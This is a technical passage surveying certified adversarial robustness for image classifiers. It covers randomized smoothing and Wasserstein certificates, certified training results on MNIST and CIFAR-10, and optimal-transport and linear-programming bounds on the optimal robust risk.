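Nobody can compute p exactly, so it has to be estimated by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to select the candidate answer and 10,000 more to compute a lower confidence limit for p, which replaces p in the formula. The chance that the limit is too high is at most 0.001. If the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains. At the paper's noise level of σ = 0.25, 9,000 votes out of 10,000 give a limit of about 0.89 and a certified radius of about 0.31. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 0.80, because 10,000 samples cannot show that p is exactly 1.

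These certificates are statistical, and we should expect at most one false certificate among 1,000 images. They apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the network underneath it, and the smoothed classifier has to run that network many times for each prediction.

Smoothing works less well against an ℓ∞ adversary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by ε moves the image about 55ε in ℓ2 distance. The best radius above, 0.80, therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of less than 4/255. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) attributes its small ℓ∞ radii to theoretical limits on the approach.

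### A certificate for an adversary with an average budget

Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi proposed a different kind of certificate in 2018. Their adversary can move some images a long way as long as it moves others only a little. More precisely, it may replace the distribution P with any distribution Q whose optimal transport cost from P is at most ρ. This set is called a Wasserstein ball. If the cost of moving x to x′ is ‖x′ − x‖² and labels cannot change, ρ limits the average squared size of a move. For every γ ≥ 0,

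E_Q[ loss(f(x′), y) ] ≤ γρ + E_P[ max over x′ of { loss(f(x′), y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² } ].

The bound holds because the loss on an altered image x′ can be split into the loss minus a penalty γ‖x′ − x‖², where x is the original image, plus that same penalty. The first part is at most the maximum in the braces, and the penalty averages at most γρ. Under mild conditions, the best choice of γ makes the bound equal to the greatest loss the adversary can cause. For example, if x is a single number and the loss rises with constant slope a, the maximum adds a²/(4γ) to the loss. The best γ then gives a total increase of a√ρ, which equals the increase the adversary gets by moving every point a distance √ρ.

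The penalty also makes the maximum easier to compute. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for γ > L/2 the expression in braces has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find to any desired accuracy. Without the penalty, PGD can't solve the inner maximisation reliably. However, a large γ gives a tight bound only for a small ρ. The argument also requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU networks because they have kinks.

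If an adversary moves every image by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm, the average squared move is at most ε², so setting ρ = ε² also gives an upper bound on R_ε(f). Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, show how loose this bound can be for a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for any example classified correctly by a large enough margin. The Wasserstein bound adds a term for the perturbation to every example, while theirs adds one only for examples with a positive loss under attack, and there are few of these if a good robust classifier exists. For neural networks, they let the adversary choose a separate change for each path through the network. This can only make the adversary stronger, so the result is still an upper bound.

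### Training on an upper bound

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the point an attack finds, which is at most the true worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually the IBP bound. In the small network above, certified training would adjust the weights to raise the lower bound of −0.35, even though the true minimum is already positive.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that training with tighter relaxations has consistently produced worse networks than training with IBP. They cite two explanations. The first is that tighter bounds can jump or vary erratically as the weights change, which makes gradient descent less effective. The second is that IBP training drives the network towards weights for which the intervals are accurate. In the example, IBP was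 loose because raising x₁ increased the margin through one unit and lowered it through the other. If all paths from an input push the margin the same way, the worst cases can occur together and IBP gives the exact minimum. But a network without such cancellations is less flexible, which may help to explain its lower accuracy on unaltered images.

Tighter bounds sometimes help. Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that uses a tighter bound for the last step. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, it reached a certified accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 56.0% for plain IBP, and the best setting kept more of the tighter bound until the end of training. At 8/255, the best setting phased out the tighter bound almost completely.

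The strongest recent methods mix the two objectives:

(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (IBP loss).

This mixture is not a bound, but it doesn't need to be, because a verifier checks the finished network separately. Melis and colleagues replace the attack term with one that trains the network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as an adversarially trained teacher gives on the unaltered ones. As they lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

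RUB (Robust Upper Bound), a method from Bertsimas and colleagues, doesn't use layer-by-layer ranges. It applies when the adversary has an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes to all pixels. The method splits each layer into a convex and a concave part to derive an upper bound whose maximum lies at a corner of the allowed region. At each corner, one pixel is raised or lowered by the entire budget, so a 784-pixel MNIST image has only 1,568 corners to check. The bound gives a valid certificate, though checking every corner takes a lot of memory for large images.

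Their simpler method, aRUB, works for other norms but treats the network's scores as linear near the image. In the small network, it would subtract 0.2 times the gradient's ℓ1 norm of 2 from the margin of 0.45, leaving 0.05. This is exact here because no ReLU switches on or off between the image and the worst point. In general some do, and the estimate may then be too optimistic, so aRUB does not prove robustness. In their experiments, RUB did best against large perturbations, and aRUB matched the leading methods against small ones.

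### How wide the bracket is now

The table gives Melis and colleagues' results for seven-layer networks, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the budgets limit the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation.

| Data and budget | Error on unaltered images | Error under AutoAttack (lower end) | Error left open by certificates (upper end) | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.75% | 1.45% | 1.47% | 0.02 |
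| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% | 5.36% | 6.02% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.79% | 31.61% | 34.92% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.31% | 63.31% | 64.16% | 0.85 |

On MNIST at radius 0.1, only two of the 10,000 images remain undecided, so the sampling error is far larger than the gap between the attack and certificate bounds. Even on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap is only about as large as the sampling error. We therefore know the robust risk of these networks almost as precisely as a test set of this size allows.

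We know much less about the robustness of adversarially trained networks. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained one that had 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, so the network's robust error could be anywhere from about 27% to 99%. At 8/255, the corresponding network had 41.6% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified none of the images. Both networks may well be as robust as the attacks suggest, but the verifier could not prove it.

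Sometimes the brackets still settle which of two networks is more robust. On MNIST at 0.3, the adversarially trained teacher of Melis and colleagues has a robust error of at least 6.17%, because AutoAttack broke that share of the images. The certified network's robust error is at most 6.02%, so it is more robust on this test set, and no future attack can change that. However, a difference of 15 images is too small to be strong evidence about new digits. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's bracket contains the certified network's, so the brackets don't settle which is more robust.

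Progress at the larger CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, has been slow. Well-tuned plain IBP certifies about 35.3%, and the best ReLU network of 2026 certifies 35.8%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at this budget has stalled. SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz architecture, reaches 40.4%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) achieved the highest figure, 41.8%, by adding synthetic images to the training data.

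Certificates against ℓ2 adversaries have improved more. *LipNeXt* (2026) presents a 1-Lipschitz network with 512 million parameters, also trained with generated images, that correctly classifies 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It certifies 81.7% at a budget of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. These budgets are small; the largest is about 0.42.

### What a certificate says about the optimum

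Every certified network also gives an upper bound on R*(ε), because the optimum cannot exceed the robust risk of any classifier. On the test images, the results above bound the optimal robust risk by 6.0% for MNIST at ε = 0.3, 34.9% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 58.2% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For the population, sampling error adds about half a percentage point to the first bound and about one point to each of the others, and tuning on the test set may add a little more.

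A classifier that always predicts "ship" has a robust error of 90% at every budget, because a tenth of the images are ships. The bound at 8/255 is better than this trivial one but still very loose. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so this adversary is weaker than the one with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, for which Dai and colleagues computed an optimal loss of 0 on the dataset they used. The optimum at 8/255 on those images must therefore also be 0, about 58 points below the best certified bound on the test set.

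Much of that gap exists because robustness is hard to prove. The top CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, keep about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. If a verifier could certify every image that one of these networks still classifies correctly under attack, the upper bound on the optimal robust error would drop from 58% to about 26% without anyone training a better network.

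## Threes against sevens: a lower bound from matching images

Certified networks give upper bounds on the optimal robust risk. A good lower bound for images requires an adversary that chooses a separate change for each image. Bhagoji and colleagues showed in 2019 how to compute the best choice for any finite set of images in two classes.

Suppose an adversary can turn a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 into the same smudged digit. A hard classifier gives only one answer for that digit, so it gets at most one of the two originals right under attack. A soft classifier does no better, because its probabilities for "3" and "7" add up to at most 1, so its losses on the two originals add up to at least 1. If we can find 100 such pairs that share no images, then every classifier makes at least 100 errors on those 200 images under attack.

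### The transport theorem

Let N(x) be the neighbourhood of x, meaning the set of all inputs that the adversary can reach from x. Two images of different classes are in conflict if their neighbourhoods have a point in common. Bhagoji and colleagues express this as a cost:

c(x, x′) = 0 if N(x) and N(x′) meet, and 1 if they don't.

When the threat model limits perturbations to a norm of at most ε, two images conflict exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, because their midpoint is then within ε of both. This holds even if the adversary must keep pixel values within their normal range, since the midpoint of two valid images is also valid.

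A coupling pairs off all the probability mass of one class with the mass of the other. Its cost is the share of the mass that it puts into pairs without a conflict. The optimal transport cost, C(ε), is the lowest cost of any coupling. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that when the two classes are equally likely,

C(ε) = 1 − 2R*(ε).

If there are no conflicts, the transport cost is 1 and the optimal robust risk is 0. If the adversary can pair off the classes completely, the cost is 0 and the risk is 1/2. At ε = 0, only identical inputs are in conflict, and the formula gives the Bayes error.

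The lower-bound half of the theorem has a short proof. A pair drawn from any coupling is in conflict with probability 1 − cost, and when it is, any classifier's two worst-case losses on the pair add up to at least 1. The robust risk is half the expected sum of these losses, so it is at least (1 − cost)/2. The coupling with the lowest cost, C(ε), gives the highest bound, (1 − C(ε))/2.

For the other half, we need a classifier that reaches this bound.

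### Proof for a finite set of images

Suppose there are n images in class a and n in class b, all with equal weight. The conflict graph has a dot for each image and a line for each conflict, and each line joins an image in a to an image in b. A matching is a set of conflicts in which no image appears twice. A vertex cover is a set of images that includes at least one image from every conflict.

For any hard classifier, the images on which the adversary can cause an error form a vertex cover, because the classifier cannot get both images in a conflict right under attack. Conversely, any vertex cover gives a classifier that errs only on images in the cover. This classifier answers "a" on the neighbourhoods of all class-a images outside the cover and "b" everywhere else. Those class-a images are safe, and so is any class-b image outside the cover, since its neighbourhood overlaps none of theirs.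 The smallest possible number of errors is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover.

König's theorem states that in a graph of this kind, the smallest vertex cover has the same size as the largest matching. The cover can't be smaller, because it needs an image from each matched pair. To build a cover of the same size, start from a largest matching and proceed as follows:

1. Mark every class-a image that has no partner in the matching.
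2. From each marked class-a image, mark all the class-b images in conflict with it.
3. From each marked class-b image, mark its partner, and repeat step 2 until no new images turn up.

The cover consists of the marked class-b images and the unmarked class-a images. It includes at least one of the two images in every conflict. If the class-a image is unmarked, it is in the cover. If it is marked, step 2 also marked the class-b image, so that image is in the cover.

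Every image in the cover has a partner. The class-a images do because step 1 marked all those without one. If a marked class-b image had no partner, the chain of conflicts leading to it would start and end with unmatched images. We could then remove the matched conflicts along the chain and add the others to get a matching with one more pair, which is impossible because we started from a largest matching. No pair has both of its images in the cover, since the partner of a marked class-b image is also marked. The cover is therefore no larger than the matching.

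If the largest matching has M pairs, the optimal robust risk R*(ε) is M/(2n). To compute the transport cost C(ε), it is enough to consider couplings that pair the images one to one. The lowest-cost coupling of this kind contains M conflicts, each with cost 0, and n − M other pairs, each with cost 1. Hence C(ε) = 1 − M/n = 1 − 2R*(ε), as the theorem requires.

The proof for general distributions in Bhagoji and colleagues' appendix follows the same chains through an optimal coupling.

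### A worked example

Suppose each class has four images, and the conflicts are a1–b1, a2–b1 and a2–b2. The largest matching has two pairs, a1–b1 and a2–b2, so the optimal robust risk is 2/8 = 25%. A classifier can reach it by accepting errors on a2 and b1, since every conflict involves at least one of them.

Four of the eight images have a conflict, but a classifier does not have to misclassify all four. Any matching gives a valid lower bound, but pairing images greedily can give one that is too low. If we first pair a2 with b1, then a1 and b2 have nothing left to pair with, and the single pair gives a bound of only 12.5%.

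We can place the images on a line to see both players' strategies. Put a1 at 0, b1 at 2, a2 at 4 and b2 at 6, let ε = 1, and put the other four images far away from these and from each other. The adversary's best strategy moves a1 and b1 to the point 1, and a2 and b2 to the point 5. At each of these points a classifier now sees one image of each class, so it makes two errors on the altered data whatever it answers. But its answers at 1 and 5 still matter against an adversary who can respond to them:

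| Answer at 1 | Answer at 5 | Images the classifier loses | Lowest possible robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | b1 and a2 | 25% |
| a | a | b1 and b2 | 25% |
| b | b | a1 and a2 | 25% |
| b | a | a1, b2, and either b1 or a2 | 37.5% |

In the last row, the adversary can also move b1 and a2 to the point 3, which costs the classifier a third image.

*Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives similar transport formulas and concludes that practitioners should replace adversarial training with ordinary training on adversarially altered data. But in the example, ordinary training on the altered data would not favor the first three classifiers over the fourth. The adversary's best strategy determines the optimal risk, but a classifier that is optimal against that one strategy may not be robust. For inputs in ordinary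 Euclidean space, at least one such classifier is robust, since there is always a hard classifier and a strategy for the adversary that are best replies to each other (Pydi and Jog, 2022).

### Computing the bound

The algorithm follows from the theorem. It computes the distance from every image of one class to every image of the other, then replaces each distance with 0 if it is at most 2ε and with 1 if it is larger. Finally, it finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total, for which Bhagoji and colleagues used a standard routine from the Python library SciPy. With 2,000 images per class there are four million distances, but they don't depend on ε, so they only need to be computed once.

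König's theorem still applies when the classes differ in size, and the optimal robust risk is the size of the largest matching divided by the total number of images. If the images have different weights, Dohmatob's version of the problem is a linear program that minimises the total unmatched weight.

The method requires no training, and its result is the exact optimum for the given images. The classifier that reaches this optimum may be little more than a lookup table of those images, so the result doesn't establish how far the bound applies to new images. With three or more classes, pairs of images are no longer enough to find the exact optimum.

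### Results on three image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the algorithm to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. From each dataset they used classes 3 and 7, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They chose this pair arbitrarily, and other pairs gave similar results. They took 2,000 training images from each class and limited the adversary's perturbations in ℓ2 norm.

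For comparison, they adversarially trained a three-layer convolutional network on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a larger network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, these architectures can separate the two classes with 99.9% accuracy on the first two datasets and 97% on CIFAR-10. They then measured each network's loss under a PGD attack on the same images.

The networks' loss was above the optimum on all three datasets. The gap grew with the budget and was especially large on CIFAR-10. Since PGD can miss damaging changes, the true gaps may be larger.

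Training also stopped converging when the budget exceeded 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A change of length 1.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each pixel value by only about 7/255. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that at these budgets much of the altered data lies close to the decision boundary, which makes the problem very hard.

On CIFAR-10, however, the classes are farther apart, so the adversary needs a much larger ℓ2 budget than on the other two datasets to reduce every classifier to guessing. Pydi and Jog ran the same calculation on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and found that the optimal risk was still 0 at a budget of 3, twice the budget at which training failed on cats and horses. The failure of training at 1.5 therefore probably has more to do with the network and the training method than with conflicts between images.

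Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the bound gave almost no information. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 0.5 lets the adversary turn every image the same grey, so the optimal risk is 1/2. Below that budget, the optimal risk was almost always 0 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel, so if one pixel is black in a 3 and white in a 7, the adversary cannot make the two images match until ε reaches 0.5. Adversarial training worked well up to 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the optimal risk rose above 0 only for budgets over 0.2, while the defences of the time had shown robustness only up to 0.1.

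### Adding noise to the images

Pydi and Jog considered it unreasonable to expect an optimal risk of 0 on real photographs at a very large budget, so they looked for a bound that would stay above 0. They replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it, which is like training on many noisy copies. To bound the optimal risk of the noisy data, they paired the original images and applied the Gaussian formula to each pair. A pair at distance d contributes Q((d/2 − ε)/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value and Q is the normal tail probability from the Gaussian section.

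For cats and dogs at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the bound rose from 0 to 0.25 when they set σ to half the average distance between images of the two classes. They conclude that no algorithm can have an adversarial error below 0.25 at this budget, even when trained with this noise. But the bound applies to noisy test images, so a classifier trained on noisy images and tested on the original ones could do better.

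The noise is also extreme. If paired images are about as far apart as the average pair, d/2 equals σ, and the formula gives 0.25 only if σ is about 9, or about nine times the full range of a pixel value. Even without an adversary, the same formula would give an error of about Q(1) = 0.16. The calculation shows how to get a non-zero bound from a finite dataset, but the resulting number is not very informative about photographs.

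### Bounds for continuous distributions

Pydi and Jog also found a shorter proof of the transport theorem for general distributions. It uses Strassen's theorem, a classical result on transport with costs of 0 and 1. Write p_a and p_b for the distributions of the two classes, and A^{2ε} for the set of points within 2ε of a set A. Strassen's theorem gives

C(ε) = sup over closed sets A of { p_a(A) − p_b(A^{2ε}) }.

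For any closed set A, a classifier can answer "a" on every point within ε of A and "b" everywhere else. The adversary cannot cause an error on a class-a example in A, and it can cause one on a class-b example only if that example lies within 2ε of A. The robust risk is therefore at most (1 − p_a(A) + p_b(A^{2ε}))/2. Choosing A to maximize the difference in Strassen's formula reduces this to (1 − C(ε))/2, which matches the lower bound. A 2022 extension covers classes that are not equally likely by allowing some of the mass of the larger class to stay unpaired.

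The theorem also suggests a way to find the optimum by hand, which is to guess a coupling and a classifier and check that their bounds agree. Pydi and Jog used this method for several distributions on a line. For two uniform distributions, the best classifier assigns the narrower class its own interval plus a margin of ε on each side.

They also solved the case of two Gaussians with different variances, which the earlier formula does not cover. Suppose both have mean 0 and their standard deviations are σ₁ > σ₂. The best classifier assigns the points between −m and m to the narrow class and all others to the wide one. The threshold m is the point where f(m + ε) = g(m − ε), with f and g the densities of the wide and narrow classes. The best coupling shifts the tails of the narrow class outwards by 2ε, leaves the middle where it is, and makes smaller moves in between. The optimal risk is

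R*(ε) = 1/2 − Q((m + ε)/σ₁) + Q((m − ε)/σ₂).

With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the threshold is 1.36 without an adversary, and the Bayes error is 0.339. At ε = 0.5, the threshold moves out by almost 2ε, to 2.35, and the optimal risk rises to 0.455. Keeping the old threshold would give a robust risk of 0.519, which is worse than guessing.

When the best coupling is out of reach, a cruder one still gives a valid bound. Pydi and Jog and Dohmatob independently derived one from the Wasserstein distance W₁, the smallest average distance between paired points. If the average distance is W₁, at most a share W₁/(2ε) of the pairs can be more than 2ε apart, so

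R*(ε) ≥ (1 − W₁/(2ε))/2.

This bound is often too loose to use. In the earlier example, where one class is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the other is entirely at 0, W₁ is 1/2. At ε = 1/4 the bound is 0, although the true optimum is 1/4.

Dohmatob also derived bounds that require only a rough idea of how spread out each class is. His cost has a threshold of ε instead of 2ε, so the versions here are converted to the 2ε scale. Suppose an example of either class lies further than t from the centre of its class with probability at most α(t), and let D be the distance between the two centres. If two examples are both within ε − D/2 of their centres, they are at most 2ε apart and in conflict. Pairing the examples at random therefore gives

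R*(ε) ≥ 1/2 − α(ε − D/2).

A second bound applies when both classes have equal weight, and uses only s², the average squared distance of all examples from some fixed point. The bound is R*(ε) ≥ (1 − s²/ε²)/2, which is informative only when ε is larger than s.

These bounds show that an adversary with a large enough budget can defeat every classifier, but they can greatly overstate the budget needed. For two Gaussian classes with 784 features, a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, and centres 0.5 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, the exact formula gives an optimal risk that reaches 1/2 at ε = 0.25, where the adversary can make the two classes coincide. With the standard tail estimate for Gaussian noise that Dohmatob uses, the first bound does not come within 0.01 of 1/2 until ε is about 0.74. Random pairing is wasteful here because it does not use the fact that one class is a shifted copy of the other.

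### Whether an optimal classifier exists

For continuous distributions, R*(ε) is an infimum, a value that classifiers can approach but might not reach. Without an adversary, we can reach the infimum by choosing the most likely label at each point separately. With an adversary, the label we choose at a point affects every example within ε of it, so we have to choose all the labels together.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, proved that an optimal robust classifier exists for any norm, provided that at least one of the two classes has a density. Their proof uses the universally measurable sets, a family that is larger than the Borel sets and on which the robust risk is always defined. The extended version corrects two errors in the original paper, which stated the result without the density condition. The optimal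 classifier need not be unique, as the three equally good classifiers in the worked example show. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives an example on the real line where the optimal risk is 1/2, and both a classifier that always gives the same answer and one that switches its answer at 0 achieve it.

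## Ten classes: linear programs and optimal transport on MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, but the matching argument gives the exact optimum only for two classes. With more classes, an adversary can sometimes turn a 4, a 7 and a 9 into the same image. The conflict graph records only conflicts between pairs, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a conflict hypergraph, which lists every set of images that the adversary can merge into one.

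### The conflict hypergraph and its linear program

Each example v in a finite dataset has weight p_v. A set of examples is a conflict set (a hyperedge of the hypergraph) if its members all have different labels and the adversary can move all of them to the same input. With K classes, a conflict set has at most K members. Every non-empty subset of a conflict set is also a conflict set, as is any single example.

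For a given soft classifier, let q_v be the probability of the true label of v at the worst input the adversary can reach from v. The adversary can move all the members of a conflict set to one input, where the classifier's probabilities add up to 1. Their values of q therefore add up to at most 1. Dai and colleagues proved that nothing else limits the classifier, so

1 − R*(ε) = max Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1 for every conflict set e.

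This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

The proof turns any q that meets the constraints into a classifier. At an input x′, the classifier gives each class a probability equal to the largest q_v among the examples v of that class that the adversary could have moved to x′. The examples that supply these values, one per class, form a conflict set, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. Any remaining probability can go to any class. The classifier therefore gives v's true label a probability of at least q_v wherever the adversary moves v.

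Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here it is

min Σ z_e, subject to z_e ≥ 0 and Σ_{e containing v} z_e ≥ p_v for every example v.

The dual describes the adversary's strategy. For each conflict set e, the adversary picks an input that all the members can reach and moves at most z_e of each member's weight there. The constraints require the z_e of the sets containing an example to sum to at least that example's weight, so all of its weight can be moved. Since no class has more than z_e at the chosen input, a classifier can correctly classify at most z_e of the weight there, and at most Σ z_e in total. If the sum for an example v exceeds its weight in an optimal strategy, then q_v = 0 in every optimal solution, so the best classifiers do not protect that example.

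### Three points and the value of a coin toss

Suppose three examples from three different classes each have weight 1/3 and lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. An ℓ2 adversary with ε = 1 can merge two of them if the sides are at most 2 long. It can merge all three only if the centre of the triangle is within 1 of every corner, which requires sides of at most √3 ≈ 1.73.

With sides of 1.9, the examples conflict only in pairs. Adding the three pair constraints gives q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 3/2, so the best accuracy is 1/2. A soft classifier achieves this by giving probability 1/2 to each of two classes wherever their neighbourhoods overlap. The adversary's best strategy sets z = 1/6 for each pair, moving half of each example's weight towards each of the other two. A hard classifier can protect only one of the three examples, because any two conflict, so its error is 2/3.

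With sides of 1.7, the adversary moves everything to the centre, so the optimal error is 2/3 for both soft and hard classifiers.

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, solve the same example for arbitrary weights. If w is the largest weight, the best accuracy is w when all three examples can merge, and the larger of w and 1/2 when they conflict only in pairs. The possibility of merging all three therefore matters only if every class has less than half the weight. (Dai and colleagues derive the same values, but their text prints these accuracies as losses.)

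The soft classifier does better because the adversary has to choose the altered input before the label is randomly drawn, so it may know the probabilities but not the outcome. A hard classifier has to assign each overlap to one class, and the adversary can move the other class's example there. The soft classifier loses its advantage if the adversary can predict the draw, or if the operator always outputs the most probable label.

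Randomising also makes the optimum easier to compute. The best hard classifier corresponds to the heaviest set of examples in which no two conflict, and finding such a set is NP-hard in general. This difficulty disappears with two classes, because hard classifiers already achieve the soft optimum.

Against an ℓ∞ adversary, if every two of three examples conflict, all three conflict jointly, because their neighbourhoods are boxes with parallel sides, and such boxes share a common point whenever every two of them overlap. Randomising can still help. Suppose five equally weighted examples with labels a, b, a, b and c form a ring in which each conflicts only with the two next to it. The optimal error is 1/2 for a soft classifier, which can give every example's correct label a probability of 1/2, and 3/5 for a hard classifier, which can protect at most two of the five.

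Dai and colleagues found that soft classifiers had an advantage on three round Gaussian clouds in the plane, each centred 3 units from the origin. They compared the optimum with the better of two hard classifiers, one that divides the plane into three sectors and one that always gives the same answer. With a variance of 0.05, the better hard classifier matched the optimum up to about ε = 2.5 and then fell behind. If the centres are evenly spaced, an adversary can move any two of them to the same point once ε reaches 2.6, but can move all three to the same point only once ε reaches 3, much as in the triangle.

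*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves the broader result that for any given deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier outperforms it. This cannot hold in the game described here with only two classes, so it depends on how the paper sets up its own game. The paper's randomised defence reached 0.55 accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training, although a stronger attack could lower both figures.

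A simple way to randomise is to train several networks and pick one at random for each input. For each example, no single perturbed input can raise the networks' average loss above the average of their separate worst-case losses. The mixture's robust risk is therefore at most the average of its members' robust risks, which is no higher than the worst member's. Averaging the networks' outputs and choosing the class with the highest score gives no such guarantee. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) constructs two linear classifiers in the plane whose deterministic combination has a higher robust risk than either of them alone.

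### Leaving out the larger conflict sets

The exact program is far too large to solve for a full dataset. With K classes of n images each, there are (1 + n)^K combinations, including the empty one. That is about 10²⁰ for ten classes of 100 images and 10³⁷ for the CIFAR-10 training set.

Against an ℓ2 adversary, a set of images with different labels is a conflict set if it fits inside a ball of radius ε. Dai and colleagues compute the radius from the distances between the images, so the number of pixels hardly matters. If D is the matrix of squared distances and **1** is a column of ones, the sphere through all the images has radius r with

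r² = 1 / (2 · **1**ᵀD⁻¹**1**).

For an equilateral triangle with side length s, this gives s/√3, as above. The formula gives the smallest enclosing ball when no entry of D⁻¹**1** is negative. Otherwise, a subset of the images determines the smallest ball.

Dai and colleagues save computation by dropping all conflict sets with more than m members. The result is the optimal loss in the game introduced earlier, where each altered input comes with a list of m possible labels, so it is a lower bound on the optimal loss without the list. In the triangle with sides of 1.7, a list of two labels rules out one class at the centre, so the classifier does as well as if the examples conflicted only in pairs. The bound for m = 2 is therefore 1/2, while the true optimum is 2/3.

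Giving every example a probability of 1/m satisfies all the remaining constraints, so the truncated bound cannot exceed 1 − 1/m. The bound is at most 1/2 with pairs alone and 2/3 with triples, while the optimal loss for ten equally likely classes can reach 9/10. Truncation is therefore useful only at budgets where the optimal loss is still fairly low.

García Trillos and colleagues proved in their 2024 paper that the error of truncation is at most

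Σ_{k > m} (k/m − 1) × (the sum of z_e over conflict sets of size k),

where z is an optimal strategy for the full problem. Their argument splits each large merger evenly into mergers of size m, which the truncated adversary can still carry out. In the triangle, the full strategy merges three examples with z = 1/3, so the limit for m = 2 is (3/2 − 1) × 1/3 = 1/6, which is exactly the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

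Large conflict sets matter only as much as the best attack uses them, however many exist. García Trillos and colleagues give an example with six points in three classes, arranged as a small triangle with sides of 1 inside a larger one. Each inner point can pair with an outer point of another class about 2.02 away. At ε = 0.6, the best attack merges the three inner points and leaves the outer ones alone, for an optimal loss of 1/3. At ε = 1.02, the inner points can still merge, but the best attack instead pairs each one with an outer point, which raises the loss to 1/2.

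### Combining two-class bounds, and a bound from above

The exact optimum for two classes takes little computation, so Dai and colleagues also combined the results for all pairs of classes. Let a_ij be the optimal loss when only classes i and j are present. The adversary has to choose a pair of classes from the label alone, before it sees the image, and tells the classifier which pair it chose. If s_ij is the share of class i for which it announces the pair i and j, the bound is

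max over s of Σ_{i,j} P(i) a_ij s_ij,

where P(i) is the probability of class i, each row of s adds up to 1, and s_ij = s_ji. If the classes are equally likely, the adversary divides them into pairs so that the average two-class loss is as high as possible.

This bound is looser than the one from conflicting pairs of images. At an ℓ2 budget of 3 on MNIST, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 had much higher losses than all the others. A real adversary can move each 9 towards a 4 or a 7, depending on which the image resembles, while the weaker adversary has to divide the 9s between the two without using the images themselves.

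To get an upper bound on the optimal loss, one can arrange the examples in random order and keep each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with. No two kept examples conflict, so a hard classifier can protect them all. An example with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1), so some hard classifier has an accuracy of at least Σ p_v/(d_v + 1). This is the Caro–Wei bound, a standard result about graphs, and the resulting upper bound on loss holds for both hard and soft classifiers.

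Dai and colleagues improved it by making some examples more likely to come early in the order. An example v with weight w_v survives with probability w_v divided by the sum of w_v and the weights of all the examples that conflict with v. They used the solution q of the program with pairs only as the weights. If every value in q is 0 or 1, the upper and lower bounds both equal the optimum. When many values are 1/2, as in the triangle, the gap between the bounds widens.

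The table gives the computing times that Dai and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 4. They used ten processors.

| Method | Bound on the optimal loss | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting pairs of images | Lower | 3 minutes |
| Conflict sets of up to three | Lower | 2.9 hours |
| Conflict sets of up to four | Lower | Unfinished after a day |
| Combined two-class results | Lower | 5.5 minutes |
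| Caro–Wei | Upper | 3 minutes |

### The same problem as optimal transport

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim independently reached an equivalent problem that also covers continuous distributions. Suppose the adversary has moved every example. At each input, the best classifier chooses the class with the most weight there, so its accuracy is the total of these largest weights. To minimise this total, the adversary looks for a distribution of mass λ over the inputs that is as small as possible but still large enough to cover every class:

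1 − R*(ε) = min λ(X), such that each class fits under λ after moves of at most ε.

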